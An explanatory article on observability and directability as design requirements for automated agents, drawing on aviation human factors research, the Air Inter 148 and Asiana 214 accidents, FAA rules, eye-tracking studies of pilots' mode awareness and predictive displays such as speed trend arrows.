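# Observability and directability as design requirements for automated agents

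## What do observability and directability mean?

Observability and directability are properties that designers can build into a machine that works on its own while a person remains in charge. An automated agent is observable to the extent that this person can tell, from what it shows, what it is doing, what it will do next and what its limits are. It is directable to the extent that the person can easily change what it does while it works, at a level that suits them. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, formulated both requirements for aircraft cockpits and control rooms, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s. Both now apply to robots, cars, and agents in which a language model chooses the steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor.

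An automated agent is any machine or program that pursues a goal over several steps without a human command for each step. Its supervisor is the person who oversees it and may intervene, such as a pilot, a driver, a control-room operator or someone at a laptop. Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example. The driver sets 120 km/h, and the car holds that speed until its radar detects a lorry ahead, then slows to 85 and keeps a steady gap. Holding a speed and holding a gap are two modes, which are settings that determine how an automated system responds to inputs and what it controls. The car switches between them without a command. After ten minutes behind the lorry, the driver may well have forgotten the set speed, even though the dashboard showed it the whole time. When the lorry turns off, the car accelerates. Observability concerns whether the driver had the set speed in mind, and directability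 concerns whether the driver can change it to 100 by tapping a button or can only brake.

An airliner's automatic flight system controls the path over the ground, the climb or descent, and the thrust. It has several modes for each and makes some mode changes by itself. A strip on the pilot's main display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active. A pilot who is mistaken about the active mode may take an action that suits the mode they believe is active but is wrong for the actual one. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how the crew may then see the aircraft fly past the point where its descent should have begun, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

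### From too much automation to too little feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman attributed such trouble to automatic equipment that left the crew little or no trace of its work to follow, whereas a common diagnosis by the late 1980s was that aircraft had too much automation. He granted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread.

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. A voluntary report to NASA from 1987 describes a milder case. The second officer of a three-engine jet noticed that one fuel tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing on another. The captain then saw that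 the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance without alerting the crew.

Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. To the captain, the flying would be just as automatic, but a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably say so, prompting the others to investigate. Norman argues that automation causes trouble because its intelligence is at an awkward middle level. It can take over control, but it can't handle every abnormal situation or provide the running commentary that human colleagues give without thinking. His remedy is to make it either less intelligent or more so. He explains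 that feedback is missing because the equipment works without it, so an engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level can do so without adding any.

Norman's *The “problem” of automation* (1990) bases its argument on three cases and a thought experiment. One case is the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were low and got no reply, which was not unusual because this captain rarely replied. Automation played no part, so Norman takes the crash as evidence that the problem is silence rather than machinery. It is equally evidence that human crews can fail to communicate. In a United Airlines simulator study that he cites, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground". The talkative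 first officer in the thought experiment is therefore an ideal colleague, and a machine that copied the average first officer would have some of the same faults. The argument still supports the narrower point that a supervisor who receives no comment on a growing problem will usually learn of it late. Fifteen years after the essay was published, Norman added a note that it was still relevant, especially with automation on its way into cars.

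Pilots had been making the same complaint in the form of questions. Earl Wiener, who studied crews on early computerised airliners, reported some of these questions in 1989, and Woods and Sarter added others from conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots who ask "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" or what it will do next are asking for observability. Pilots who ask "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" are asking for directability, as are those who know there must be some way to get the system to do what they want but cannot find it.

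These are paraphrases of what pilots told the researchers, so they should not be counted. The more important finding behind them is that crews generally realized they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, not from the displays, and by then there might be little room to recover. Woods and Sarter call such an episode an automation surprise. They judge the risk to be greatest when a system acts without an immediately preceding command, its user has a faulty picture of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future activity. Any one of these conditions is usually tolerable on its own. Even a thermostat, which acts without a command and shows almost nothing, rarely causes anyone serious trouble.

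Woods and Sarter drew on Charles Billings, whose books on aviation called for "human-centred" automation, in which designers start from the difficulties of the crew's work and fit the technology to them. *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011), a blog summary, lists the features Billings found to be common in failures: complexity the user cannot see, hidden connections between functions, actions the machine starts by itself, and inadequate feedback. He also held that people cannot stay aware of a system by watching it passively. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, adopts this idea, citing Billings for the requirement that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation.

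Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, then presented the two requirements together under their current names. In their account, observability lets users see what automated agents are doing and will do next "relative to the state of the process". A descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, for example, means little to a pilot who has lost track of where the descent should end. Directability lets users redirect the machine's activities fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods want designers to build in both from the beginning. They argue that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly, and that an accident inquiry that blames "human error" overlooks all the days on which the same people kept the system working.

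Neither requirement can substitute for the other. Woods and Sarter point out that a user who can follow a machine's reasoning but cannot influence it can identify what is wrong with its solution, but can only correct it by taking over by hand. If the only control is an off switch, either the machine or the person must do the whole job. The machine works without using what the person knows, or the person takes over as the situation is getting worse and loses the machine's help when it is most needed. Earlier studies of space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation had found this all-or-nothing division to be a poor form of cooperation. A directable agent lets its supervisor change part of the work, or its general course, while the rest continues.

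### The substitution myth

Automation changes the work people do, so they may need to see and steer even a machine that does its job well. Human factors researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that a machine can take over a task while everything else stays the same. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this assumption underlies the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which designers once used to divide up work. The lists treat the job as fixed, but people adapt their skills and routines to new equipment. The main question then becomes how people and machines work together, rather than which of them does each task.

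Supervision is the most obvious piece of new work. Someone has to set the machine up, know what it is doing, judge whether that is appropriate and step in if it is not. None of these tasks existed before. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, conclude that people's role becomes more important as automation grows more powerful, partly because automation changes the feedback that operators receive. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they did not have enough time to teach the new systems, although many people had expected automation to reduce training costs. One manager said, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) traces many unintended consequences to the belief that automation replaces people.

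The new work also tends to come when the crew is already busy. When something goes wrong, they have more to monitor, discuss and decide, and if the automation is awkward to consult or instruct, they have to deal with that in the same few minutes. Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that help when the workload is light but get in the way when it is heavy.

Automation does save labour. Norman notes that newer airliners fly with two pilots where older ones needed three, and that most of the time one would be enough. The myth is the belief that the remaining work stays the same. That work consists largely of understanding the machine and correcting it, which is enough to justify requiring observability and directability.

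### Why available data are not yet observability

Designers who accept the case for feedback often respond by adding more data, such as another indicator, another alarm or a longer log. In the fuel-leak flight, the data were already there. The autopilot moved the real control wheel, so any of the three people in the cockpit could have seen the imbalance from the wheel's position. When Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report of the original flight.

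Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish data availability, which means only that data are present somewhere in some form, from observability, which concerns the mental work needed to get meaning out of them. The less work a display requires, the higher the observability. Observability depends on the data, the observer and the situation together, so no one can judge it from the display's specification alone. Their test is whether a set of displays helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. The flight mode annunciator does badly on this test. It shows the correct mode to a pilot who thinks to check, but one pilot told them that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it".

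Control rooms are the clearest example of abundant data with low observability. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) quote a flight controller about the lightning strike on Apollo 12. All the alarm lights came on at once, so they "were absolutely no help at all" in working out what had gone wrong. An operator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant said after the 1979 accident that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Woods and colleagues describe a data availability paradox, in which technology makes ever more data available but people's ability to interpret it does not keep pace.

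Their counter-example is a crude computer printout. In 1977 a radio telescope in Ohio was recording signal strength in 50 channels, printing one character per channel every 12 seconds, with digits for values up to nine and letters for higher ones. The page looks meaningless to a layman, but an astronomer, Jerry Ehman, saw the sequence 6EQUJ5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. He knew that U stood for a signal about thirty times the background, and that the rise and fall matched a source in the sky passing through the telescope's beam. The printout worked because its layout let an expert see a departure from the ordinary. Much of observability may therefore come from the observer, which should concern anyone designing for supervisors with less training than Ehman had.

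Woods and Sarter say a display should have three properties. It should be transition-oriented, giving good feedback about events and changes as well as the current setting. It should be future-oriented, showing the supervisor what should happen next and when. And it should be pattern-based, so that the supervisor can spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate values. For the leaking jet, the display might mark the moment when the autopilot began to hold the wheel off centre, estimate how long it could go on doing so, and show a visibly lopsided shape. Woods and Sarter's model for such a display is the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position and its route ahead in one picture. They admit that an equivalent for climbs and descents is much harder to draw, and they warn against adding a separate alarm for each gap, because the alarms soon compete for the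 crew's attention.

### Two other meanings of the word

Engineers use "observability" in an older and stricter sense. In control theory, a system is observable if one can work out its complete internal state from its outputs over time. For example, the state of a trolley on a straight track consists of its position and speed. The trolley is observable with a position sensor, because one can calculate its speed from successive positions, but not with only a speed sensor, because one can't tell where it started. For a linear system with n state variables, where the state x changes as dx/dt = Ax and the sensors deliver y = Cx, the test is whether the matrices C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹, when stacked, have rank n. The test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes an observer who has unlimited time and calculates without error. Such an observer could have calculated the leaking jet's imbalance from its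 control wheel, but the crew had other things to do and did not.

Software operations borrowed the term "observability" from control theory. *Observability, insights, and automation* (Bailey, Wright and Boyette) defines it as the extent to which an operations team can understand the internal condition of a complex system from its external outputs. In practice, programmers make their services emit logs, measurements and traces of individual requests. The definition mentions understanding, so it is closer to the human factors sense than the mathematical definition is, but most of the effort goes into emitting the data. In *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023), a software engineer complains that every commercial tool contains an unstated model of how people perceive and think, and that the makers never cite the decades of research on this. A complete log of every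 file a language-model agent opened and every command it ran may be excellent observability in the software sense, but a supervisor with two minutes to read four hundred lines may still not know what the agent is doing.

### Predictability, and how much is enough

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues recast these ideas as ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They started with people who work together and asked what a machine would need to take part. Five challenges matter most here. An agent must be predictable enough for others to plan around it, and directable as conditions and priorities change. It must also make its status and intentions obvious to its teammates, help manage their attention, and help limit the effort of coordination.

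The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* adopts several of these demands and identifies two awkward consequences. The requirement to make an agent's targets, capacities and upcoming actions obvious directly contradicts the advice, which developers sometimes hear, that good automation goes unnoticed. An agent that adapts itself to its supervisor may also become harder to predict, even though the adaptation is meant to help.

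Attention is the hardest of the five. An agent should signal that it is struggling before it fails, so it has to distinguish hard work from real trouble. Fixed alarm thresholds trigger too early in some cases and too late in others. In 1989, Norman thought that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that could comment sensibly on anomalies its programmers had not foreseen. Language-model agents can now comment on almost anything, and the difficulty is deciding which comments deserve a reply. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a recent essay on software agents, quotes an engineer who compares the agents' requests for help to those of small children. One child wants a juice box opened, another has a bleeding finger, and both sound equally alarmed. Woods (2025) was still asking, in a seminar that December, how to design AI agents that work collaboratively when disruptions arise.

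The challenge about cost limits all the others, because people need time to read each signal and make each correction. This interaction burden, the time and attention that watching and directing an agent takes, can cancel out whatever the agent saves.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) shortens the list for robot builders, keeping observability and directability and adding predictability. This third requirement is that one's actions should be predictable enough that others can reasonably rely on them when planning their own. It overlaps with observability, in which Christoffersen and Woods had included "what it will do next", but a system can have one without the other. A robot that displays its plan and then departs from it every few minutes is easy to observe but hard to rely on, while a washing machine shows very little but behaves the same way every time. *Coactive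 Design* also makes all three requirements mutual, so the robot should be able to observe, predict and direct the person as well.

In one of their examples, a guide dog makes up for a blind person's inability to see the way ahead, but this creates a new need, because the person now has to control where the dog goes. Delegation in general works the same way. Handing over a task meets one need but creates a need to direct whoever does the task, which directability meets.

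Johnson and colleagues write that the designer's goal is "sufficient" observability, predictability and directability to support the ways in which the person and the machine depend on each other, and that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Suppose a household robot is fetching a drink from the refrigerator, a task they use to illustrate what a robot needs to be able to do. Its owner may want to know that the battery will not last the trip, and may want to tell the robot halfway through to bring the other can. A live view of its path calculations would only distract the owner. How much is sufficient depends on the job and on the kinds of help the designer has decided to support, and the paper gives a method for working that out for each task.

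## How do pilots know what mode the automation is in?

Pilots read the modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels along the top of the main display. On a Boeing 777 it has three columns. The left column shows what the autothrottle is doing with the engines, the middle shows how the autopilot is steering left and right, and the right shows how it is controlling the climb or descent. Green labels are active modes. Smaller white labels beneath them are armed modes, which a pilot has selected but which take control only once some condition is met. Airbus annunciators work on the same principle, with more columns and different colours.

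The pilots choose modes somewhere else, on a panel of knobs and buttons below the windscreen. Pressing a button there amounts to a request, and the strip shows whether the request took effect. In a routine descent the labels might change like this:

| What happens | Thrust | Lateral | Vertical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft cruises along its stored route | SPD | LNAV | VNAV PTH |
| It reaches the point where the descent begins | IDLE, then HOLD | LNAV | VNAV PTH |
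| A controller assigns a heading; the pilot selects it, and a rate of descent | SPD | HDG SEL | V/S |
| The aircraft nears the altitude set on the panel | SPD | HDG SEL | ALT |
| The pilot presses the approach button | SPD | HDG SEL (LOC armed) | ALT (G/S armed) |
| The aircraft meets the radio beams that lead to the runway | SPD | LOC | G/S |

In SPD, the autothrottle adjusts the engines to keep a speed. In HOLD, it leaves the thrust levers where they are. LNAV and VNAV PTH follow the route and height profile stored in the flight management computer. HDG SEL and V/S follow a compass heading and a vertical speed the pilot has dialled in. ALT keeps the aircraft level, and LOC and G/S follow the two beams.

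The pilot causes only two of the five changes after cruise. The others happen when the aircraft reaches a certain place or height. At the start of the descent, the vertical label doesn't change, although the aircraft goes from level flight to losing perhaps two thousand feet a minute. A pilot has to look at the thrust column to see that anything has happened.

A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). The researchers also found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the stored flight plan.

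### Why modes confuse people

The same input has different effects in different modes, just as pressing a car's accelerator has a different effect in reverse gear. Unlike a gear lever, which stays where the driver put it, an airliner's automation can change modes without a command. Some of these changes are planned, like the level-off in the table. Others are reversions, in which the system drops into another mode, often because it cannot continue in the present one. The mode a pilot read on the strip a minute ago may therefore be out of date.

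The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US regulator's guidance for manufacturers, gives the example of altitude capture, the brief mode in which the aircraft levels off. During it, the pilot's actions may affect the aircraft differently. The guidance also lists errors with the controls themselves. Crews have confused the speed knob with the heading knob, and they have entered wrong values where a single control sets more than one kind of target.

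### Air Inter 148: one knob for an angle and a rate

A control of that kind is the main suspected cause of the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992. The crew had planned to approach from one direction and land from the other. The controller warned them that this would mean a delay, so they accepted a different approach and followed the controller's radar headings towards it. The captain noted that the new approach called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The headings brought the aircraft in to the left of the approach path, so the crew had to correct their track, prepare the aircraft for landing and begin the descent in a short time.

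The A320's autopilot panel had one knob and one small window for setting a descent in either of two modes. In flight path angle mode the pilot set an angle, and in vertical speed mode a rate in feet per minute. A separate push-button switched between the modes. According to the FAA's accident-lessons page *Airbus A320-111*, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", leaving off the last two zeros.

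The two commands have very different effects. An aircraft flying at 140 knots over the ground, a typical approach speed, covers about 14,200 feet per minute. On a 3.3-degree descent path, it loses about 820 feet per minute (14,200 × tan 3.3°). The Air Inter flight was descending at 3,300 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after starting down, it hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

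The French Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) states that the investigators could not establish the reason for the high rate with any certainty. They thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode or set the wrong value. They considered a fault in the panel very improbable, although a panel of this type did corrupt a value in September 1992.

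Whatever caused the descent, the crew had several chances to notice it. The name of the active mode was next to the number in the window. The main display showed a vertical speed four times the proper value, an unusually low nose and a rising airspeed. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. The Commission of Investigation attributed much of the failure to the two pilots, who barely spoke to each other and skipped many of the required call-outs. The airline had also not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, because early versions had given too many false alarms in trials.

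The displays still had a part in it. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) points out that the navigation screen showed the aircraft's horizontal position on a map but had nothing comparable for its height. Both pilots were busy with the sideways correction, which the map made easy to follow, and left the vertical path to the autopilot. The investigators doubted that training alone would prevent a repetition, because similar disruptions could weaken other crews' cross-checking.

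They asked for the A320's panel to show its targets in unambiguous units and for the main display to repeat the target rate or angle. The aircraft now has both features, and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". They also criticized every new airliner of the time because pilots had to look straight at small groups of letters and figures and decode them, and a pilot who got the wrong impression from a glance was unlikely to get any warning. The same criticism would apply to most airliners flying today.

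### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilot flying wanted to descend faster to reach the proper glide path, and selected a mode called flight level change speed, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed, and the pilot pushed the nose down and continued the descent. The NTSB found that none of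 the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed the change to HOLD. The NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, add that the pilot flying did not call out the new vertical mode, and that the other pilot was setting the flaps at almost the same moment. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137.

Pulling the levers back was reasonable, but its effect depended on the mode. In SPD, the autothrottle would have moved them forward again to maintain speed, but in the mode the pilot had just selected, pulling them back ended speed control altogether. The label on the strip was accurate but poorly chosen. HOLD refers to the position of the levers, and someone glancing at it could easily think the autothrottle was maintaining the speed.

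HOLD exists to make the autothrottle easier to direct. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that in older aircraft a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. With HOLD, the pilot just moves the levers and the autothrottle does not override the change. Because Boeing had made it easier to take over the thrust, pilots were more likely to do so without realising it.

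Asiana and the investigators disagreed about how much this mattered. The airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, it also argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, that Boeing should have designed it to do so, and that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, listed as the first contributing factors the complexity of the automatic systems and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The NTSB also listed the crew's communication, training, supervision and fatigue. The airspeed was on the main display throughout, where any of the three pilots could have read it, but a pilot who believes the automation is controlling the speed has less reason to look.

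### What regulators require

After an accident at Nagoya and other events, the FAA set up a team to study automated flight decks. In 1996 the team reported that incidents in which crews lost track of the automation's modes were occurring "to an unacceptable extent".

The current American rule on flight guidance systems, 14 CFR 25.1329(i), dates from 2006. It requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". The previous rule required an indication of only the current mode. Under both versions, the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. The 2006 rule also added a general duty to design the controls, indications and alerts to minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing.

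The difference matters because a strip that names only the present mode doesn't show the pilot which mode comes next or that the mode has just changed. Even so, the longer list would probably not have prevented either accident. European authorities had certified the A320 under a special condition that already required the cockpit to indicate the active mode and every mode the pilot had armed. On the Asiana flight, the strip showed HOLD. The information the rule requires was available in both cockpits, but nobody used it.

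In paragraph 44 of its 2014 circular, the FAA recommends that the strip show what the system is doing, what it will do and what its targets are. Active and armed modes should appear in different places and colours. When an armed mode becomes active, the display should draw attention to the change, for example with a box that flashes for about ten seconds. Sounds should be reserved for special cases. The system should also make it clear when a mode the pilot selected fails to engage, or when two of the pilot's commands conflict, as when a pilot selects a climb and then an altitude below the aircraft.

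Manufacturers may satisfy the rule in other ways, since a circular of this kind describes one acceptable method. The same paragraph also contains an unusually frank admission. Experience in service has shown that announcing a mode on the display may be too unclear, or not compelling enough, to make crews aware of a change, particularly when they are busy. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed the change, and to add an alert where necessary. (The circular treats separately the alerts that should come before an autopilot reaches its limits.)

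### Where pilots actually look

Researchers have tracked pilots' eyes to measure how strongly the strip draws their attention. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published the best-known experiment in 2007. Mumaw had already described the set-up in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk for Boeing. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew the Boeing 747-400 for a living, each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. Three times, the researchers replaced a label on the strip with one that made no sense for that phase of the flight, twice in the vertical column and once in the thrust column.

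The false labels stayed up for several minutes. According to *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a review for NASA by Mumaw, Billman and Feary, eleven pilots looked at the first false label, ten at the second and ten at the third. The pilot said that something was wrong in only one of those 31 cases.

This result is striking but somewhat unfair to the pilots, because only the label changed and the aircraft went on flying as it should. A pilot who compared the strip with the instruments might sensibly have trusted the instruments. The pilots' response to another event in the same flight is harder to excuse. When they entered a new cruising altitude they had been given, the system went into a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft stays level when it reaches the point where it should start descending. The pilot has to return the system to VNAV PTH before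 that point, and four of the 20 did. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label and not acted. The remaining seven either never looked at it or had their eye-tracking data lost for that stretch. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, and could not explain why it hadn't.

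These nine pilots had read the mode label but had not understood what it implied, so a brighter label would have helped them little. The same research group tested pilots' knowledge of the vertical modes after the flight and found gaps. In his talk, Mumaw blamed training courses that teach pilots how to operate the automation but not why a mode exists or when to use it. He said pilots must work out the rest on ordinary flights, where the system gives them little feedback.

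The experiment also recorded how often pilots checked genuine mode changes. They did not look at the strip within 20 seconds in 34 per cent of the cases where they had changed the mode themselves, 31 per cent of the automatic changes they were likely to expect, and 40 per cent of those they were less likely to expect. Ideally, unexpected changes would attract the most attention, but pilots have no reason to look for a change they don't expect, and a green box around a few letters was evidently not enough to make them look.

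Airlines try to close this gap by having pilots call out every mode change. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tested the practice in 2006 with six crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each crew flew from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles, and the 12 flights contained 521 mode changes. Mumaw and colleagues report that the pilots called out 146 of them. In 114 of these cases, the pilot spoke before looking at the strip, so they were calling out the mode they expected to see. Calling out an expected mode still gives the other pilot information, but it cannot reveal that the system has entered a different one.

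The eye-tracking data covered 418 of the changes. The pilots looked at 47 per cent within ten seconds and at another 13 per cent within the next ten. They had still not checked the other 40 per cent after 20 seconds. The FAA's suggested box, which flashes for about ten seconds, would have disappeared before anyone looked at it in roughly half of these cases.

The most recent FAA-funded review, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), finds that pilots generally prefer what Sarter calls raw data, meaning the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. Pilots in the 2007 experiment spent 2.5 per cent of their time looking at the strip that displays the automation's mode, in glances averaging 0.4 seconds, and the share in an Airbus A340 simulator was 4.7 per cent. When other researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots in mid-flight and asked similar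 questions each time, the pilots could recall altitude, speed and position well, but often knew only that some mode was engaged, not which one.

A NASA simulator study of ten crews flying approaches found higher figures. At least one pilot was looking at the strip for about 12 per cent of the flight. The pilot flying checked it every 9.5 seconds on average, and the other pilot every 4.1 seconds. Part of the difference from the 2007 figures comes from counting both pilots, and part from studying only approaches. The figures that Mumaw and colleagues collected also show that pilots look at the strip more when modes matter more. In one A320 study, both pilots spent 2 per cent of their time looking at it during an automatic approach and 16 per cent during a go-around, when the crew breaks off the landing and several modes change at once.

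Eye tracking also has limits. A pilot can look at a label while thinking about something else, and can notice movement in peripheral vision without looking at it directly. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other measures, and consider a correct, timely action probably the best evidence of awareness. By that standard, the VNAV ALT result, with four correct actions from 20 pilots, deserves more weight than any of the percentages.

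Watching raw data is often a good strategy, and it would have been enough to save the Asiana flight, but it fails when two modes produce the same behaviour now and different behaviour later. In cruise, an aircraft in VNAV ALT flies at the same height and speed as one in VNAV PTH, and only the mode label distinguishes them until the point of descent.

### Other ways to announce a mode change

When pilots are looking elsewhere, a designer can try to reach them through another sense. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested small vibrating devices worn on the wrist. Pilots who felt a vibration at an uncommanded mode change detected more of the changes, and reacted faster, than pilots who had only visual cues, and the vibration did not disturb their other visual tasks. But a vibration does not indicate what the new mode means, so it would not have helped the nine who read VNAV ALT and carried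 on. Airliners do use touch for one urgent warning, by shaking the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall, but wrist vibration for mode changes remains experimental.

A simpler approach is to put the signal where pilots already look. The display in *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) draws a green border around the speed, altitude or heading reading that a mode change affects. Twenty participants, not all of them pilots, tried it in a simulator. They took in the information with shorter looks than on the conventional display, and rated their workload lower. These results are encouraging, and the change would be cheap, but they are only indirect evidence that pilots would know the mode. The pilots in the 2007 experiment also gave the strip very short looks, and missed a great deal. A more convincing test would put the automation in an inappropriate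 mode and count how many airline pilots corrected it.

Neither idea helps much when a pilot sees the label but misunderstands it. In the late 1990s, Michael Feary and colleagues at NASA tried to solve that problem by changing the words. Their strip named what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing or descending to a given target, instead of the control mode behind it. They tested three groups of airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots with extra training in the logic of vertical guidance did better than those without it, and pilots with both the training and the new strip did better still. Both of these groups had the same training, so the additional gain can reasonably be credited to the display. The large manufacturers nevertheless kept their mode names, and a pilot flying in VNAV PTH today still sees the same letters in level cruise and in a descent.

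Sarter's review describes a newer proposal for a cockpit eye tracker that would detect when a pilot had neglected an important indication and make it more conspicuous. The equipment can already do this for a limited set of data. The difficulty is deciding whether the pilot should have been looking there. Sarter also held three focus groups with 12 pilots, instructors, designers and safety specialists, and concludes that nobody has established what good scanning looks like for each pilot's role and each phase of flight. Without that standard, a display that rearranged itself according to the pilot's gaze could add to the confusion by making more changes that the pilot did not command.

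## How can a display show what automation will do next?

The flight mode annunciator shows pilots which modes are armed to take over, but not when they will do so or what path the aircraft will then follow. Pilots have to work that out themselves, and Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World say the complex rules behind vertical navigation sometimes make that difficult.

Operators need to know early what automation will do next because every correction takes time. Suppose an airliner on approach is losing 1 knot a second with its engines at idle. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice and push the thrust levers forward, and the engines take another seven to deliver enough thrust, the aircraft loses 12 more knots before it stops slowing. A display that shows only the present speed would have to alert the pilot while the aircraft is still at least 12 knots above the lowest safe speed.

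Pilots often notice much later than that. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated approaches by selecting a descent angle. During one approach, an experimenter engaged the vertical speed mode instead, the same mix-up that investigators suspected in the Air Inter crash. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft strayed significantly from the glide path.

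A display can show where an aircraft, car or robot will go if it keeps moving as it is now. It can also show the agent's planned actions, such as leveling off at 3,000 feet or taking the next exit, or what would happen if the supervisor changed a setting. Many designs combine these approaches, which use different information and fail in different ways.

### The speed trend arrow

The simplest forecast needs only a measurement and its rate of change:

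predicted value = present value + rate of change × look-ahead time

An aircraft flying at 137 knots and losing 1 knot a second will be at 127 knots in ten seconds. Many cockpit displays draw this forecast as an arrow or line beside the speed scale. The line in Garmin's *Airspeed Indicator* shows the forecast for six seconds ahead, so its tip would be at 131 knots. The line appears as soon as the aircraft starts to slow down, when the speed has hardly changed.

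The display also has to estimate how quickly the speed is changing. The system described in Eclipse Aviation's *Section 14. Primary Flight Display (PFD)*, a manual for a small jet, uses the change in speed over the last two seconds. This averaging smooths out gusts but delays the forecast. If the aircraft held 137 knots until a second ago and has since slowed to 136, its average loss over the two seconds is half a knot a second. The arrow therefore points to 133, although at its current rate of slowing the aircraft will reach 130 in six seconds.

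A longer look-ahead makes the forecast less accurate, because the formula assumes a constant rate. If the rate changes by *a* every second, the forecast is wrong by ½*a*T² after T seconds. With *a* at 0.1 knots per second, the error is 1.8 knots after six seconds, 5 knots after ten, and 180 knots after a minute.

### Why the forecast must include the mode

The formula also leaves out what the automation is about to do. Two Boeing 777s at 137 knots, both losing 1 knot a second, would show identical trend arrows even if one had its autothrottle in SPD and the other in HOLD, like the Asiana aircraft. Only the aircraft in SPD would recover, because its autothrottle would soon add thrust, while the other's levers would stay at idle.

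Height forecasts have the same weakness. For an aircraft passing 4,000 feet and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the formula gives 2,500 feet a minute later. If the pilot has set 3,000 on the panel, the aircraft will level off there and the forecast is a false alarm. The opposite error is more dangerous. A straight-line forecast may show a steep climb reaching the assigned altitude in time when the aircraft is losing speed and the automation is about to switch to a mode that climbs less steeply to protect the speed.

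Evans, Kramer and colleagues (2019) tested cues for both the trend and the state of the automation in *Usability Evaluation of Indicators of Energy-Related Problems in Commercial Airline Flight Decks*. Airline crews flew a NASA simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 787. The autothrottle failed silently in cruise, or on the way into a holding pattern, while a message distracted the crew. With the conventional display, the aircraft had lost a median of 25 knots by the time the pilots noticed. White crosses on the speed scale, which meant that the automation was not controlling speed, reduced the loss to 16 knots. An acceleration cue next to the flight-path symbol reduced it to 13.

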